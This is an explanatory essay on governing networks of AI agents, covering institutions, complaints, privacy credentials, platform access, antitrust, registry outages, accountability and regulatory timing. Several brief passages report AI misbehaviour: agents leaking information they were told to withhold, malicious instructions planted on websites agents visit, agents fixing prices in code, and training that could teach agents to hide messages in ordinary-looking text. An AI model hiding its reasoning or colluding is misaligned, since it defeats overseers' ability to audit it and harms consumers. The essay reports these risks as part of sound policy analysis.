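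Dividing the powers among several institutions means none of them has to be good at everything. Stock markets work this way. The exchange can halt trading, a clearing house makes sure both sides pay, a regulator supervises them, and courts hear disputes. If the exchange neglects a problem because trading is profitable, the regulator can step in.

Reid and colleagues use the term polycentric governance for a system of several independent authorities. The political economist Elinor Ostrom found that communities can often protect a shared resource without a central manager. In one of her examples, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, listed their fishing spots each September and drew lots for them. Every boat then moved one spot along each day, so everyone had a turn at the best ones. If a boat took the wrong spot, the crew whose turn it was would soon find it there. The fishers also gave the list to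 the mayor and the local police, so they had official support if a dispute escalated.

The fishers, however, knew each other and could easily spot a cheat, whereas agents on the open internet may be anonymous and gone within minutes. Dividing powers among institutions also makes it easier for each to assume that another is responsible for a problem.

Dividing the powers among several institutions still looks like the best of the three options, because the jobs require different abilities. Standards bodies can specify identities and logs, platforms can run the checks, safety institutes can collect incident reports, and regulators can compel those who refuse. But one authority must have a duty to act when a problem is nobody else's job. In an emergency, it would also need the power to order several platforms to halt at the same time and to protect those that comply from legal claims.

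### Who hears the complaint?

Baronchelli asks whether a person harmed by the combined dealings of many agents can reach someone with the authority to put it right. Hobbes wrote that an agreement made by a representative within their authority binds the person they represent. By that reasoning, each traveller is responsible for their own agent's booking, but no traveller authorised the overall pattern of bookings that emptied the second guesthouse.

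Existing complaint procedures mostly require a decision that someone can challenge or a company they can blame. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, lets a business contest a platform's decision to remove or demote its listing for breaking the rules, but here the platforms made no such decision. In court, each company could say that its few bookings made no difference. *Governing AI Agents with Democratic 'Algorithmic Institutions'* (Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça, 2026) argues that institutions still lack ways to assign responsibility when AI agents play a central part in decisions with collective consequences.

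The owner may not know what went wrong. Baronchelli cites a study in which Laurito and colleagues asked language models to choose between comparable products or academic papers. The models favoured descriptions written by other language models more strongly than people did. So the agents might be copying each other's bookings, or they might be passing over a description because the owner wrote it without AI. The two problems would need different remedies, and the owner has no access to data that could show which one is occurring.

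UK law offers a partial model. Certain consumer groups can make a "super-complaint" about any feature of a market that seems to harm consumers significantly, without accusing a company of breaking the law. The Competition and Markets Authority has to respond within 90 days. In 2018 Citizens Advice complained that loyal customers were paying more than new ones for services such as insurance and broadband. Many companies did this, so no single one was responsible. The financial regulator later banned the practice for home and motor insurance.

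The ban took effect in January 2022, more than three years after the complaint. The procedure also protects consumers rather than guesthouse owners. A version for agents would have to be faster, open to small businesses, and able to order temporary changes. For example, an authority could tell all three platforms to hide the number of recent bookings from agents for a month. If the second guesthouse then began to fill up, the authority would have found both the cause and a remedy.

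## What does ecosystem-wide coordination cost?

An authority would need booking records from all three platforms to find out why travellers' agents avoid the second guesthouse. Those records would also show where thousands of people slept, on which nights and perhaps with whom. Nearly all of these people have done nothing wrong, and many would rather the authority didn't have this information.

### Privacy

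Suppose a woman's agent books a clinic appointment, contacts a divorce lawyer and applies for a job in another city in one week. Each needs to know something about her, but if her agent shows all three the same ID, anyone who obtains their records can piece together what she is planning.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), written for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, describes a deep tension between accountability and privacy. The records that let an auditor trace an agent's actions across organisations also let someone build a profile of its owner.

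Records can be revealing even without names. *AgentDID* (2026) notes that repeated checks on an agent's identity and status can expose patterns in its behavior. Chan and colleagues warn that attackers could use leaked logs to pick valuable targets, then plant malicious instructions on the websites those agents visit most. They add that losing anonymity could discourage whistleblowers and people with new ideas.

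Selective disclosure, which means proving one fact without revealing the rest, solves part of the problem. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) explains that an agent can use a zero-knowledge proof to show a shop that its owner is an adult without revealing the owner's personal details. Tomašev and colleagues add that an agent can make a fresh proof each time, so the clinic and the lawyer could not tell from the proofs that they had dealt with the same agent.

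But the clinic still needs the woman's name, and the employer needs her CV. *The End Of Universal Lifelong Identifiers* (2025) warns that AI makes it easier to match IDs meant for a single service with permanent ones. In studies cited by Reid and colleagues, agents disclosed information they had been instructed to withhold, for example while justifying a decision. Refusals can also reveal information. An agent that turns down every Tuesday afternoon for two months has probably revealed a regular appointment.

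A valid proof also does not guarantee that the agent is working properly. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that credentials cannot show whether somebody has manipulated an agent's reasoning.

Complete privacy would also weaken defences against dishonest agents. If nobody can link two proofs, the supplier with 180 false reviewers can use one credential for all 180 reviews. One compromise is a credential that gives its owner a different, lasting pseudonym on each site. A marketplace could then see that all 180 reviews came from one owner, while the clinic and the lawyer still could not match their records by pseudonym.

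With such pseudonyms, an authority watching the three booking platforms could not tell whether 300 bookings came from 300 travellers or from 100 who each used all three. This hardly matters for the guesthouse problem, because the authority needs only totals, such as how often agents chose each guesthouse when they could see recent bookings and when they couldn't. Tracing an attack across platforms does require linking identities, but a court could order that case by case. Platforms could therefore avoid much of the loss of privacy by reporting statistics routinely and revealing identities only when an investigator has a specific reason to ask.

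### Who can shut an agent out?

A shop that can recognise trustworthy agents can also recognise a competitor's agent and turn it away. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity is partly about this. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports Amazon's complaint that Perplexity's shopping agent used customers' accounts without identifying itself as AI. Perplexity replied that Amazon objected because agents "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Both may have a point, since undeclared agents make it harder for Amazon to protect accounts and declaring them makes them easier to block.

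A judge barred Perplexity's agent from Amazon's site in March 2026, and a federal appeals court lifted the ban in August. The court reasoned that the customer, using Perplexity's tool, is the one who accesses Amazon's site, so Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had broken computer-hacking laws. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which had filed a brief against Amazon's interpretation of those laws, gives this account in *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes the court as saying that a ban "would impair consumer choice". The court left its decision in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

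The decision makes it harder for Amazon to use hacking law against Perplexity, but it doesn't require Amazon to help the agent get in. If a law made every agent identify itself, platforms could block competitors' agents more easily. A regulator that wants such a law may therefore also have to limit the reasons for which a dominant platform can exclude an agent.

Outside the big platforms, many websites block bots to prevent abuse, and this blocks well-behaved agents too. A proposed standard called Web Bot Auth would let an agent sign its requests so that websites can recognise it. South expects that this could produce a two-tier web that admits identified agents and restricts anonymous ones. Cloudflare, which protects websites against attacks, is among the companies supporting the proposal. If most websites relied on a few such companies to decide which agents to admit, those companies would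 in effect control agents' access to the web.

The operator of an identity or reputation system could also refuse to recognise a competitor's. Chan and colleagues compare this to a restaurant that cannot move its Yelp profile to Google. A seller's agent with five years of good reviews on one marketplace would have to start again on another, so its owner might stay even if the fees doubled. The EU's Digital Markets Act has pushed large messaging services to work with competitors, but it is unclear whether similar rules could apply to agents.

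Small companies also find fixed costs harder to bear. Suppose it costs $50,000 a year to certify an agent, keep the required logs and take part in joint tests. A company with 10 million transactions a year pays half a cent per transaction, while one with 10,000 pays $5. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes that disclosure duties take account of a company's size. But one person can start thousands of agents, so it may be better to base the duties on how many agents a company runs and what those agents can do.

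### When safety cooperation becomes a cartel

In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. German carmakers had met to discuss the technology for cleaning diesel exhaust, and had agreed not to compete by cleaning it better than the law required. The Commission did not object to their agreement on a standard filler neck for the cleaning fluid.

The same distinction should apply to agents. Competitors can usually agree on a message format, as long as others can use it too, but they take a serious legal risk if they agree that nobody will test agents more thoroughly than the minimum.

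Joint testing is harder to classify. If 40 sellers test their pricing agents together, each may learn how the others respond to a price cut, which is information a cartel would want. An independent tester could avoid this by telling each seller only its own result. The marketplace would be a poor tester if it also sells products, because it would learn its competitors' strategies.

Emergency halts raise a similar problem, since three booking platforms that agree to stop selling for an hour are competitors agreeing to restrict supply. They would be legally safer if a regulator ordered the halt. Legislators can also exempt companies from antitrust claims, as the US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 did for companies that exchanged information about cyber threats. An exemption for agents would have to exclude prices and sales plans, or companies could use safety meetings as cover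 for collusion.

### Shared systems can fail everywhere at once

On 20 October 2025, a software fault emptied the internet address record of one Amazon database service in Virginia. Snapchat, Roblox and many other services that depended on Amazon's systems had trouble for hours.

A shared registry of agent identities could fail in a similar way. A registry that works 99.9% of the time is unavailable for nearly nine hours a year. If agents refuse to trade whenever they can't reach it, they all stop at once. If they trade anyway, an attacker can get around the identity check by knocking the registry offline. Web browsers faced the same choice when checking whether an issuer had cancelled a website's certificate, and most accepted the certificate if the check failed.

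A second registry would reduce downtime. If each worked 99.9% of the time and they failed independently, both would be down at the same time for about 32 seconds a year. But they would have to hold the same entries, so a false entry in one would soon reach the other.

South suggests limiting how many operations a credential allows, because cancelling credentials quickly across many organisations is still largely unsolved. A limit could also help during an outage, when an agent with five purchases left could keep trading and a thief who stole its credential could make no more than five. Somebody would still have to count the purchases across different shops.

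Companies can share a message format while using different models, so common standards do not have to make agents more alike. But most companies may use the same free software to read that format, and a flaw in it would affect them all. Strict certification could also leave only two or three approved models, which would increase the risk that many agents would fail at the same time.

A registry could make this risk easier to see. Reid and colleagues note that in open settings no company can observe how far the agents around it rely on the same models. If each registration listed the agent's model, a regulator could measure this. But publishing each agent's model would help attackers look for a flaw that affects the largest number of agents. The registry could publish only totals, or give them to the regulator alone.

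### Blaming the system

Suppose the 40 sellers' agents pass a joint test and prices rise anyway. Each seller can point to its certificate. The tester can reply that the market has changed since the test, and the marketplace's operator can say that prices never reached the level that triggers its circuit breaker. It is hard to hold anyone accountable when so many have contributed, a difficulty that Tomašev and colleagues refer to as the "problem of many hands".

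*Virtual Agent Economies* recommends that the law treat a coordinated group of agents as a single accountable entity, much like a company. This could help victims get paid, but it could also give each member less reason to be careful. If 40 companies share a $1 million bill equally, each pays $25,000. A company that saved $100,000 by skipping safety work would still be $75,000 better off, even if its agent had caused all the harm.

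Legislators can reduce this danger by keeping every company's existing duties when they add rules for the system. US courts can generally find a company careless even if it followed every safety regulation, and they could do the same when a company's agent has passed a joint test. Each new rule also needs to name who must carry it out, so that a marketplace responsible for the circuit breaker, for example, cannot blame the sellers when the breaker fails.

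Interaction rules can also make it easier to establish who was at fault, as a shared log of handovers would have done in the case of the spoiled medicine.

### Making agents readable

A shared log is of little use if investigators can't understand the messages in it. Reid and colleagues describe a trade-off between legibility (whether people can read what agents write) and capability, because agents may plan and coordinate more efficiently in compressed formats.

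Suppose a delivery network's agents exchange a million messages a day and the model costs $5 per million tokens. At 200 tokens each, messages in ordinary English cost $1,000 a day. A code that needs only 20 tokens per message would cut this to $100.

Routine messages, however, can often be both short and easy to check. An entry such as "parcel 881, refrigerated, 9 hours out of fridge" is shorter than a paragraph of prose and easier to check. The conflict is more serious when agents reason about difficult problems. Training that improves a model's results can make its reasoning harder to read, and Reid and colleagues point out that Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5 discusses this effect. A developer that insisted on readable reasoning might therefore fall behind one that didn't. Reid and colleagues add that training could even accidentally teach agents to hide messages in ordinary-looking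 text.

A less burdensome rule would require a readable record only when an agent commits its owner to something, such as a payment or a contract. Agents could work out the details in any format. But this rule would not catch two sellers' agents that fix prices in code and then record ordinary sales, so markets with a high risk of collusion may need a stricter one.

### The case for acting early

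In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube within the country and accidentally brought it down worldwide. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell each other which routes they can offer, and BGP has no built-in way to verify their claims. Chan and colleagues note that networks have been slow to adopt a verifiable version. Each network has to pay to switch but gains little until enough others have switched.

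Reid and colleagues, writing for the Gradient Institute, expect the same difficulty with agents, so they argue that shared infrastructure is cheaper to build early. Informal conventions among agents could also become hard to change and outlast the agents that started them. But their report makes no policy recommendations, so it supports building infrastructure early more than it supports any particular law.

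### The case for waiting

BGP also shows the risk of setting standards early. It spread before its designers could know how much people would depend on it, and its wide use then made it hard to fix. Rules written now for agents could become hard to fix for the same reason.

The technology is changing quickly enough that rules requiring specific infrastructure are likely to become outdated. For example, in January 2025 Chan and colleagues proposed separate website entrances for agents, which became less attractive once agents could use ordinary websites. A law requiring every website to build one would have lost part of its justification.

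Adding protection later sometimes works, too. The Model Context Protocol originally had no way to check who was connecting. South reports that its developers added authentication after feedback from users. The fix had a weakness, because letting any program register created many anonymous clients, but the developers did not have to start over.

Governments may also choose the wrong technology. Tomašev and colleagues discuss the criticism that ambitious government "missions" tend to pick winners and undervalue decentralised efforts. For example, a law that required every agent to use the Agent Name Service would give the service's operators great power before anyone knew whether it was the best design.

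### What the timing depends on

A rough calculation shows where the two sides differ. Suppose an identity system costs $10 million to build now and has a 50% chance of turning out wrong and needing a $20 million replacement. The expected cost of building now is $20 million. If adding the system in two years would cost $30 million, building now is better. If it would cost only $12 million, waiting is better unless the delay causes more than $8 million of harm.

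Nobody can estimate these numbers reliably, but they clearly differ between measures. An identity format is expensive to change once millions of agents use it, whereas an operator can change a circuit breaker's threshold in minutes. There is little reason to decide on both at the same time.

| Measure | Cost of adding it late | Cost of getting it wrong | Timing that limits regret |
|---|---|---|---|
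| Common format for IDs and logs | High, because every agent in use has to change | High, unless the format allows new versions | Start now, with voluntary use |
| Readable records of payments and contracts | Nobody can recreate the missing records | Low, apart from storage and privacy risks | Start now, and delete old records |
| Circuit breaker on one platform | Low | Unnecessary halts | Try it in a pilot and adjust it |
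| Compulsory joint testing | Some collusion goes unnoticed | Wasted money, especially for small firms | Start when agents handle a set share of sales |
| Duty to use one particular identity system | Moderate, if several systems already work together | High, because its owner gains power over access | Avoid if possible |

### Limiting regret

Regulators can make early rules easier to correct by specifying a result instead of a product. For example, a rule could require companies to be able to identify, within 24 hours, the owner of any agent that makes payments. Companies could do this with the Agent Name Service, a competitor or something that doesn't exist yet.

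Other rules could take effect only above a threshold. For example, a marketplace might have to organise joint tests once agents make 10% of its sales, so small markets with few agents would pay nothing. The rule could also expire after three years unless legislators renewed it. Designers of technical standards can similarly let old and new versions run side by side while companies switch.

Pilots would help set the details. Tomašev and colleagues recommend limited, gradual rollouts that proceed only with the support of all stakeholders. Gradual rollouts make sense, but requiring everyone's support would give a veto to any platform that profits from the problem. A regulator could instead announce a date on which the rule takes effect unless the pilot shows that it does more harm than good.
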